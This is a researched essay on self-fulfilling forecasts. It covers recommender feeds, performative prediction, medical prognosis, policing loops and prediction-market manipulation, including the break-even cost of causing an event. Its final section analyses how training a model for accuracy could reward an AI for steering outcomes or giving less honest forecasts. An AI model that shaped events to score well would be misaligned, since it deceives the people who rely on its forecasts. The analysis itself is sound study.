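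Some evidence suggests that the influence goes beyond the number of stars people report. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), some of the same researchers assigned ratings to songs at random and found that people would pay more for songs with higher ratings. But willingness to pay more a few minutes later doesn't show a lasting change in taste. The rating experiments also apply to a kind of website that has become less common. Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up or down in 2017, and large platforms now rely mostly on what people watch, click and buy.

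### Do recommendations change people's tastes?

The fear is that a system detects a user's slight interest in a subject and shows them more of it, their interest grows, and the system responds with still more. Researchers have often demonstrated this loop in simulations. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), for example, a group at DeepMind modelled users whose interests change in response to what the system shows them, and found that those interests could drift to extremes. But it is uncertain whether real users respond this way, and a simulation that assumes they do can't settle the question.

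Some simulated feedback loops don't require tastes to change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated systems that learned from choices their own recommendations had influenced. Users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that such effects may become visible only after a system has been used for some time.

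Recommendations on real platforms change what people consume. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) describes a field experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users that compared podcast recommendations based on each person's music history with recommendations of podcasts popular among similar people. The personalized recommendations raised podcast listening by 29% and reduced the variety of each listener's podcasts by about 12%. The reduced variety could mean that the recommendations shaped people's tastes, or that they matched tastes people already had.

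A recommendation can influence a choice by telling people that a film exists or by persuading them that they will enjoy it. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) described a plan for a long-running field experiment to separate these two effects. The later results, from the film site MovieLens, showed that persuasion mattered more, especially for less experienced users. This is closer to the chain from forecast to belief to action, but the beliefs are about particular films, and people can learn that they will probably like a film without their tastes changing.

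### Reordered feeds on Facebook, YouTube and X

Among the possible lasting effects, those on political attitudes are the best studied, because researchers can measure attitudes with surveys outside the platform. The table covers four large projects: *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026), *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) and *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025).

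| Platform | What the researchers changed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Showed the newest posts first instead of using the algorithm | Three months | None detected on polarisation or the other main attitudes |
| X, 2023 | Switched the algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | Switching it on made some opinions more conservative; switching it off had no comparable effect |
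| X, 2024 | Moved hostile political posts up or down | Ten days | Warmth towards the other party changed by about two points out of 100 |
| A copy of YouTube with real videos | Offered slanted or balanced recommendations | Short viewing sessions | Little or none on policy opinions |

The YouTube experiments are the most direct test of whether recommendations create the preferences they predict. Liu and colleagues altered YouTube's actual recommendations for nearly 9,000 people, giving some of them choices that leaned heavily to one side, and found only limited effects on opinion. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) trained automated accounts on the viewing histories of real people, then let some of the accounts follow the recommendations. For heavy viewers of partisan videos, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing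 than the people had chosen for themselves. Both results are evidence against the idea that YouTube's algorithm generally pushes people towards extremes, although a few sessions can't show the effects of years of viewing.

Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on X. They used a browser extension, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did for search, with a language model that identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder. The change was only two points on a 100-point scale, though the researchers compare it with about three years of the ordinary trend in these feelings in the United States. It may fade once the feed goes back to normal.

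The Facebook experiment and the 2023 experiment on X may have measured different things, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. Facebook's users had used the algorithm for years before the researchers switched it off. If it had already changed their opinions, there is no reason those opinions should have changed back in three months. Gauthier and colleagues could test switching the algorithm on as well as off, because some X users already had chronological feeds. Opinions changed only when the algorithm was switched on. If the experiment had tested only switching it off, as the one on Facebook did, it would have found no change in opinions.

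The difference could have other causes. X and Facebook promote different posts, and Facebook took emergency measures around the 2020 election that changed its normal algorithm during the study. In January 2026, X published code for a newer system built on the technology behind its Grok language models, so the 2023 result may not describe the feed people see today.

As of late 2026, the field experiments provide evidence of modest effects on particular opinions, but not that recommender systems generally make people more extreme. The effects on X are not clearly self-fulfilling forecasts either. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and a feed that pushes users in one direction can persuade them whether or not it predicted their interests correctly. Researchers could test for a self-fulfilling effect by giving similar people different predictions and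 seeing whether their tastes followed.

The behavior of users on X comes closest to a case of a recommender system creating the preferences it predicts. People who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. However, some of them may only have discovered accounts they would have liked all along.

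## What happens to a model that learns from outcomes it has altered?

A video site that puts a clip at the top of the page later trains its system on the clicks the clip got there. Engineers retrain many other models on data that earlier versions helped produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this process in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that gave the subject its name in machine learning. Retraining can settle on a model that best fits the data it helps produce, or it can cycle without settling. A model that settles may still forecast badly or do harm, and the data it produces may not reveal either problem.

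### Stable and optimal models

Write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people use the model, and Risk(θ, D) for its average error on data D. Machine learning usually assumes that D is the same whichever model is in use. If it isn't, "the best model" can mean two things:

- A *performatively stable model*, θₛ, is the best fit to the data its own use produces. No other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θₛ)).
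- A *performatively optimal model*, θₒ, has the lowest error after its influence on the data is counted. No other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)).

An example adapted from the 2020 paper shows the difference. A model forecasts whether pupils in two equally large groups will pass an exam. If it gives everyone a 50% chance, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group pass. Each ten-point change in a group's forecast moves its pass rate two points in the same direction.

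| Model | Forecasts for the two groups | Actual pass rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts both groups' pass rates exactly. The optimal model misses each by nearly seven points but has a lower error, because it pushes the pass rates further from 50%, and an event is easier to predict when its probability is close to 0 or 1. Retraining the optimal model on its own data would move its forecasts toward the observed pass rates but increase its error. It would also help the weaker pupils, since fewer of them pass under the optimal model than under the stable one.

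Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts:

Risk(new, D(new)) = Risk(new, D(old)) + [Risk(new, D(new)) − Risk(new, D(old))].

The first part is the new model's error on the current data, and reducing it is *learning*. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by moving the data, and reducing it is *steering*. Replacing the stable school model with the optimal one raises the first part from 0.188 to 0.194, but steering then lowers the total error by 0.011.

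### Retraining, round by round

The trial-and-error search for a correct forecast about the invented banks and outbreaks was a simple form of retraining, because each new forecast was set to the outcome that followed the previous one. The table shows the error that a bank agency and a health agency would find after each round.

| Version | Bank forecast | Error found afterwards | Outbreak forecast | Error found afterwards |
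|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 too low | 0.900 | 0.450 too high |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.075 too low | 0.450 | 0.225 too low |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.038 too low | 0.675 | 0.113 too high |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.019 too low | 0.563 | 0.056 too low |
| Limit | 0.600 | none | 0.600 | none |

The bank forecast is too low every time, as it would be if the banks were steadily getting weaker. In both cases, the stable model is the fixed point, 0.6.

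Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if three conditions hold:

- *The data respond in a limited way.* Changing the model's settings by one unit moves the data by at most ε, a measure of sensitivity.
- *The error is smooth.* Changing the data or the settings by one unit changes the slope of the error curve by at most β.
- *The error is strongly convex.* Plotted against the settings, it forms a bowl that curves upwards by at least γ everywhere.

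If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast with squared error, β equals γ and ε is the size of the feedback strength, so the feedback strength must lie between −1 and 1. In the two examples, five rounds reduce a gap of 0.3 to less than 0.01. These results assume unlimited data in each round. With a large but finite amount, retraining gets close to the stable model, but random error keeps it from settling there exactly.

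If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, the event is certain if the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

Neural networks generally break the third condition, because their error is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of their settings. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead let the data depend on the network's predictions, which is more natural because two networks with very different settings can make the same forecasts. This approach still leads to a stable model, which may not be the optimal one.

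When the data respond only weakly to the model, stable models are close to optimal ones. The 2020 paper shows that if the error is strongly convex and doesn't jump when the data change slightly, the maximum distance between any stable model and any optimal one is proportional to ε, the strength of the response. When the response is strong, stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

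### Why a stable model gives no sign of its influence

To check a model, engineers usually collect new data, train another model on it and see whether the new model does better. A stable model passes this test by definition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

When its forecast doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 in the early rounds, the bank agency could have suspected that the forecast was affecting the outcome. But a recession could have produced the same series, and once the forecast settles, there is no further rise to notice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is much harder to tell whether a model is optimal than whether it is stable. Engineers can confirm stability from the data the model produces, but to confirm optimality they would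 need to know what data every other model would have produced.

Trying the model on a small group first may not help. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the error could become if the response of people in the trial makes the forecasts come true, while the response of the wider population makes them wrong. They illustrate the result with German records of job seekers, where a forecast of long unemployment can lead to a place on a training course. The more people are sent on courses because of the forecasts, the weaker the guarantee about how well the model will work elsewhere. These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that real job seekers behave this way.

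### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as predicted: those given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts exist however people respond to them, as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits. A forecaster can find them without knowing how people respond, by publishing many forecasts and adjusting for past errors.

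The outcome's response to the forecast can even contain jumps, but then the forecaster may have to choose at random between two figures. The invented city closes its schools when the forecast reaches 0.5, which cuts the chance of an overwhelming outbreak from 0.9 to 0.2, so no single forecast is correct. But if a forecaster publishes 0.499 in three of seven such cities and 0.5 in the other four, outbreaks will overwhelm half of them on average, as forecast. This accuracy is weak, because anyone who checks the two figures separately will find rates of about 90% and 20%. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

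Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is calibrated, since the event happens half the time. But the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25. A forecast of 0% would have an error of 0.01, because the event would almost never happen, and a forecast of 100% would do equally well. The example is extreme, since the forecast almost completely determines the outcome, and it doesn't show how often calibrated forecasts are poor in practice.

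### When a poor prognosis ends treatment

Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can prevent it. The other predicts death, and doctors may respond by withdrawing life support, which can make it impossible to check whether the forecast was right.

Suppose 100 unconscious patients have a test result that doctors consider hopeless, although ten would wake up if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, who all die, and two of the other 20 wake up. The test then appears to have been right about 98 of the 100 patients, but it would have been right about only 90 if all of them had stayed on treatment. If the higher figure persuades doctors to withdraw treatment from everyone with that result, all of those patients will die and the test will appear to be right every time.

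*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For most of the 80 patients, who would have died anyway, the prognosis changed only how they died. But doctors can't learn from any of the 80 whether the test was right.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate outcomes that are missing from patient records. Of 2,391 patients at one American centre who were unresponsive after their hearts had stopped, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected severe brain damage, and the others died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Small groups of experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving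 hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of cases | 16% of cases |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The study's headline figure of 64% includes every case in which even one expert saw at least a 1% chance of recovery, and the median estimate was below 1%. The estimates are also opinions, not outcomes, and the experts knew that the patients had died. The timing is more worrying, because half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

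Better evidence comes from patients whom doctors kept treating. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life-sustaining treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single tests were sometimes wrong. Among patients tested in the first week, five of the 29 who later did well had lacked basic eye reflexes. But none of the patients with two or more bad results within 14 days recovered well.

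This makes it unlikely that combined tests appear accurate mainly because treatment was withdrawn. However, at most 33 patients could have shown a false alarm, so there could have been none even if the actual false-alarm rate were 9%. Self-fulfilling prognoses are therefore most plausible where doctors decide early or rely on one test.

### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how a prediction model can harm patients and appear to improve. In their hypothetical case, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to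 radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's record. The two groups are equally large.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone got radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After, when only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

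The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. It rises with the harmful model because the extra deaths are among patients the model had already ranked lower, as happens when low credit scores cause defaults. A helpful model can lower its own AUC if it leads doctors to give an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none, because fewer of those patients then have the predicted outcome. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might therefore keep the harmful model and abandon the helpful one.

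van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has changed nothing that matters. Either patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference for those whose care has changed. Their proofs cover only two types of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In a 2023 version of the paper, they recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

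### Retraining a model that doctors have used

In the radiotherapy example, retraining would make the model's forecast for fast-growing tumours even bleaker, and the new forecast would be correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a hospital withholds blood-oxygenating machines from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data would never show it.

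Retraining a helpful model causes a different problem. Suppose patients with a certain condition have a 40% risk of an emergency, and doctors treat anyone whose forecast is above 30%, which halves the risk. The new data show a risk of 20%, so the retrained model forecasts 20% for these patients. Doctors stop treating them, the risk returns to 40%, and the next version forecasts 40% again. Every forecast is wrong, and every other version leaves the patients untreated.

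When Scotland's health service updated SPARRA, a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions, it had to consider that the previous version might have affected the new training data. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see that version's scores and might have acted on them. Some patients may therefore have looked low-risk in the data only because a doctor had helped them.

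Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions. They assumed that doctors acted on a model's warnings and saved some patients, then retrained the model on the altered records. After one round, its specificity (the share of survivors it didn't flag) fell by between 9% and 39%. The size of the fall depends on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both.

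*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop, but the remaining patients would include many whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, perhaps because they saw signs of recovery that the model had missed.

### Predictive policing

Police forces have used models to predict where crime will happen and sent patrols there. The patrols may deter crime, which would make the forecasts self-defeating, but they may also record more of the crime that does occur, which would make the forecasts appear correct.

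Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance 60% of past records come from district A. If police divide their patrols in proportion to the records, and patrols discover all the recorded crime, 60% of the new records will also come from A. Any other starting share would persist in the same way. If residents instead report half of the recorded crimes, regardless of where police patrol, A's share falls to 55% in the next round, then to 52.5%, and approaches the true 50%. An initial imbalance is therefore more likely to persist for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims report.

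The best-known evidence of such a loop comes from simulations. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to neighbourhoods with many past drug arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city. When the researchers assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts concentrated increasingly on those places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed mathematically that a system that learns only from crimes its patrols discover can end up sending every patrol to the district with slightly more crime.

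Field trials have mostly tested whether the forecasts reduce crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) randomly chose whether officers in Los Angeles would use an algorithm's map or a crime analyst's each day. They estimated that patrolling the algorithm's locations reduced crime by 7.4% on average, although some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company selling the algorithm. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect on property crime. A later analysis of the Los Angeles trial found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's, but both maps could have reflected the same biased records.

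Chicago tried making predictions about people instead of places, using a list of those most likely to be involved in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police may have used the list to look for suspects, which would have raised listed people's chance of arrest without any change in their behaviour.

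None of these trials could detect a runaway loop in the crime records. Detecting one would take several years of retraining and a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where police patrol, such as a survey of victims.

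## What happens when forecasters profit from making a forecast come true?

An analyst who predicts that a bank will fail may cause the failure by frightening depositors. An analyst who has also bet on the failure could profit from causing it more directly, such as by sabotaging the bank's computers. Sabotage would work even if nobody else had seen the forecast, so the analyst could make the forecast come true even if the response function were completely flat, meaning that publication made no difference to the outcome.

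### How a prediction market works

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), calls these event contracts, and its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes that they often have only two possible payoffs. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If one costs 5 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 10% chance expects to get back 10 cents on average and so has a reason to buy, which raises the price. Traders who think the chance is below 5% have a reason to sell, which lowers it. The price therefore serves as a rough public estimate of the event's probability.

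These probabilities now reach many people who never bet, partly because prediction markets have partnered with newsrooms, as the Columbia Journalism Review describes. Consumers traded a record $30.8 billion on prediction markets in November 2026, according to *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). Kalshi, the largest market, accounted for $20.1 billion, more than half of it on sport.

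A bettor can make money by changing the event, but it may be easier to change the official record the exchange uses to settle the contract, or to move the price and sell before the event.

### Invented polls

In July 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll of Michigan's 2018 Senate race with the musician Kid Rock at 30% and the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, at 26%. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes an investigation by Harry Enten of FiveThirtyEight that linked the firm to a chat room for users of the prediction market PredictIt. The day after the poll, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63, then recovered to 70.

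The political scientist Michael McDonald, who gave Enten screenshots from the chat room, thought the poll's creators mainly wanted to fool the press, but suspected they also wanted to bet against traders who believed the poll. A representative of the firm denied that it aimed to move betting markets, according to the Metro Times (2017). The firm's makers said in WXYZ's *Fake polls can lead to fake news* that they had run a Google survey, so the poll may have been badly done rather than entirely made up.

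Kid Rock shared an article about the Delphi poll and later said he would take a "hard look" at running. Enten told Interlochen Public Radio (2017) that the poll had perhaps pushed Kid Rock a little closer to running. But Kid Rock had hinted at a campaign before the poll spread, and *Michigan Poll; Delaney for President* (Ellis, 2017) describes another poll, from an established firm and published soon afterwards, that suggested he could be a serious candidate. In October 2017 he said he would not run, and Stabenow won the next year. The Delphi poll clearly moved the price, may have affected Kid Rock's plans for a few months, and probably made no difference to the election.

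CSP Polling, like Delphi, was a suspect firm that year. Yeargain (2020), in *Fake Polls, Real Consequences*, writes that CSP claimed to have polled several special elections and kept publishing after FiveThirtyEight exposed it.

The motive to influence outcomes for profit has grown with prediction markets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that people can profit from fake polls on these markets just as good polls are becoming harder and more expensive to conduct. Someone published invented polls of American races in August 2026, but Kalshi and Polymarket, another large prediction market, found no trades by the polls' creator, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). Even genuine polls seem to have only small effects on turnout, so a fake poll is much more likely to change a market price than an election result.

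### Words, a war map and a thermometer

The table covers four cases from 2025 and 2026 in which someone had, or may have had, control over how a contract paid out.

| Case | What people bet on | What someone did or may have done | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, October 2025 | Words spoken on a call with investors | The chief executive recited the words | The outcome |
| Myrnohrad, November 2025 | Whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian city | Someone edited the map that settled the bet | The official record |
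| Paris, April 2026 | The day's temperature | Someone may have tampered with the sensor | The official record, if the suspicion is right |
| State of the Union, 2026 | Whether George Santos would attend | Santos bet against his own attendance | Unknown |

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by listing "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the betting market on the call's wording at $84,000. The contracts depended only on whether someone said the words, so Armstrong settled any that were still open. He told listeners that he had been following the bets, and there is no evidence that he had placed one. The market therefore influenced a person who could decide the outcome, as a poll might influence a minister, and it could do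 so without paying him.

The Myrnohrad contract depended on a map of the front line in Ukraine published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. 404 Media reported that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, Polymarket paid the winners, and the advance then vanished from the map. People had bet about $1.3 million, according to investingLive (2025). NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that the institute called the edit unauthorised and said it had not affected its assessments of the war. Nobody has publicly shown that the person who made the edit had a bet, though the timing makes that a natural suspicion.

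The temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris rose and fell sharply on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. Several new Polymarket accounts won large bets on those days, according to DL News. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each day was more than double the usual amount for Paris. The French weather service inspected the instrument, found physical signs that made it suspect tampering, and complained to the police. Those signs are stronger evidence of tampering than the winning bets alone, but they don't establish who touched the sensor or whether the winners were involved. Heating the sensor would also have changed only the recorded temperature, not the weather in Paris.

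Santos, a former congressman, is the only person in the table known to have bet on an outcome he could decide. He could win by staying home, but the bet alone doesn't show whether money changed his plans.

Other recent cases involve people who knew an outcome in advance. US prosecutors have charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). A former White House teleprompter operator is accused of using inside knowledge to bet on Kalshi (Binkley, 2026). Both are accused of exploiting information, not of influencing the capture or the speeches. Their bets may even have made the market's probabilities more accurate.

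In none of these cases is there proof both that someone placed a bet and that the bettor changed the event. There is such proof in sports betting, where small events that one person controls are the easiest to rig. In 2024, the basketball player Jontay Porter pleaded guilty to a scheme in which he left games early so that bets against his performance would win.

### When does causing the event pay?

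Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1, and a bettor can make the event happen for $9,500. Each contract then brings a profit of 95 cents. With *n* contracts, the scheme pays if

0.95n > 9,500,

which means buying more than 10,000 contracts. They cost $500 in total, so causing the event pays for any stake above $500. At this price the break-even stake is always one-nineteenth of the cost of causing the event.

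The same threshold applies to someone who thought of interfering only after buying the contracts. If the market's 5% estimate is right, 10,000 contracts are worth an average of $500 when their owner does nothing and $10,000 when the owner causes the event, so the difference is again $9,500.

A more general version allows for failure and punishment. If *m* is the price in dollars, *q* the chance that the attempt succeeds, *C* its cost and *F* the average penalty, counting the times when the bettor escapes, then the scheme pays if

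n(q − m) > C + F.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Contracts needed to break even | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | $500 |
| The attempt has only a 50% chance of success | 21,111 | $1,056 |
| The bettor has a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine | 20,526 | $1,026 |
| The price rises 2 cents for every 1,000 contracts bought | 11,358 | $1,858 |
| The contract costs 60 cents at the start | 23,750 | $14,250 |

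A bettor who can cause an event needs a much smaller stake to make a given profit when the event is considered unlikely, because each contract costs less and gains more. The bettor therefore has the most to gain from causing an event that the public forecast rates as least likely. The bettor's purchases also raise the price before the event, so the market can appear to have predicted it.

A fixed fine is a weak deterrent in this calculation. It doubles the stake needed, but only to about $1,000, and every further contract adds another 95 cents. Confiscating the winnings is a stronger deterrent because it reduces the expected gain on every contract. Still, if confiscation were the only penalty, the expected gain per contract would stay positive until the chance of being caught reached 95%. For most people, prison or the loss of a career is a stronger deterrent.

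### Small markets and limits on bets

A bettor can win only what other people stake. The Coinbase market totaled $84,000, which would be a poor reason for the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars to risk prosecution, but it might tempt a junior employee who writes the script. Small markets limit the possible profit, but they often cover minor events that are easy to arrange.

Exchanges can also cap how much each person bets. A cap below $500 would make the original scheme unprofitable. In 2017 PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. Someone who spent all of it on Stabenow at 63 cents and sold at 70 would have made about $94 before fees, too little to justify inventing a polling company. But at 5 cents, $850 buys 17,000 contracts, and a trader who then paid $9,500 to cause the event would still make $6,650. Capping the number of contracts would prevent this better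 than capping the money staked. Neither cap works if one person can trade through several accounts.

### Detection and the law in 2026

Exchanges registered with the CFTC may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and they must watch for abuse and enforce rules against it, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)*. *Kalshi flags Trump's teleprompter operator for allegedly betting on speeches* (Combs, 2026) reports that Kalshi's surveillance team flagged the operator's trades and passed them to the regulator. In June 2026, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

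Organizations that supply the official record can also protect it. The Institute for the Study of War now marks its map as unfinished while staff are editing it and posts a note when the day's changes are final. An exchange that waited for the final version before settling bets would be harder to fool with a temporary edit.

The CFTC relies on Rule 180.1 to police insider trading. It finalised the rule in 2011 and modelled it on one for company shares. The lawyer de Silva (2026) argues in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* that the rule isn't ready for this use. Ordinary criminal law can also apply. The French complaint, for example, alleges tampering with a data processing system, an offence that doesn't depend on how the law classifies the bets.

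On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a new rule on contracts about sport, war, terrorism and assassination. According to Sieroty, the old rule prohibited all of these. Kalshi argued that the ban was not absolute and traded sports contracts on a huge scale. The new rule allows most sports contracts but not those on injuries, referees' decisions or particular actions by individual players, according to a letter by Kalshi's lawyer that Sieroty cites. It takes effect 60 days after official publication, so the old rule remains in force for the rest of 2026.

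The distinction reflects how hard each outcome is to manipulate. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that contracts are especially vulnerable when one person or a few people control the event. A single player can decide to leave a match, while arranging for a country to reach the World Cup final would take the cooperation of many people. But the list of rejected contracts concerns sport. An executive can control their choice of words just as easily, and the main protection for contracts on those words is still the general requirement that exchanges avoid easily manipulated events.

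Courts also have not settled which contracts federal law covers. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 2026 that Kalshi's sports contracts are bets rather than *swaps*, a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. *Trump's CTFC Steps in to Defend Kalshi as Utah Brings Criminal Charges* (Novak, 2026) reports that Utah criminally charged Kalshi and its founders in October with promoting gambling. In the soldier's case, prosecutors argue that contracts on Maduro's capture are swaps because they are "inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). If the courts reject that argument, the CFTC's rules will be harder to use against people who bet on events they know about or control.

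From 29 January 2027, another CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The data should make it easier to spot a person betting through several accounts, or a player betting on their own match. It will help less when the person who controls the event lets a friend place the bet.

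## Does training for accuracy reward an AI system for changing outcomes?

A gambler can profit from making an event happen. A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy can also benefit, even with no money at stake. Developers reward AI systems for accuracy when they repeatedly adjust a model so that its predictions score better. This training could teach a model to influence events, but only if doing so improves its score and the training data reflect that improvement.

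### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p. The score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so on average

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A lower score is better. The first part is zero when p = q, and the second part measures how unpredictable the event is, which the report can't change. The best report is therefore the honest one. If a bank has a 0.3 chance of failing, reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25.

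Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use this score to train large language models to predict the next piece of a text.

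### Better scores for less honest forecasts

If publication changes the outcome, q becomes R(p), and the forecaster can also lower the second part of the score. For the invented bank with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected score simplifies to 0.30 − 0.1p, so it improves as the forecast rises.

| Published forecast | Probability that the bank fails | Part of the score due to error | Part due to unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
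|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
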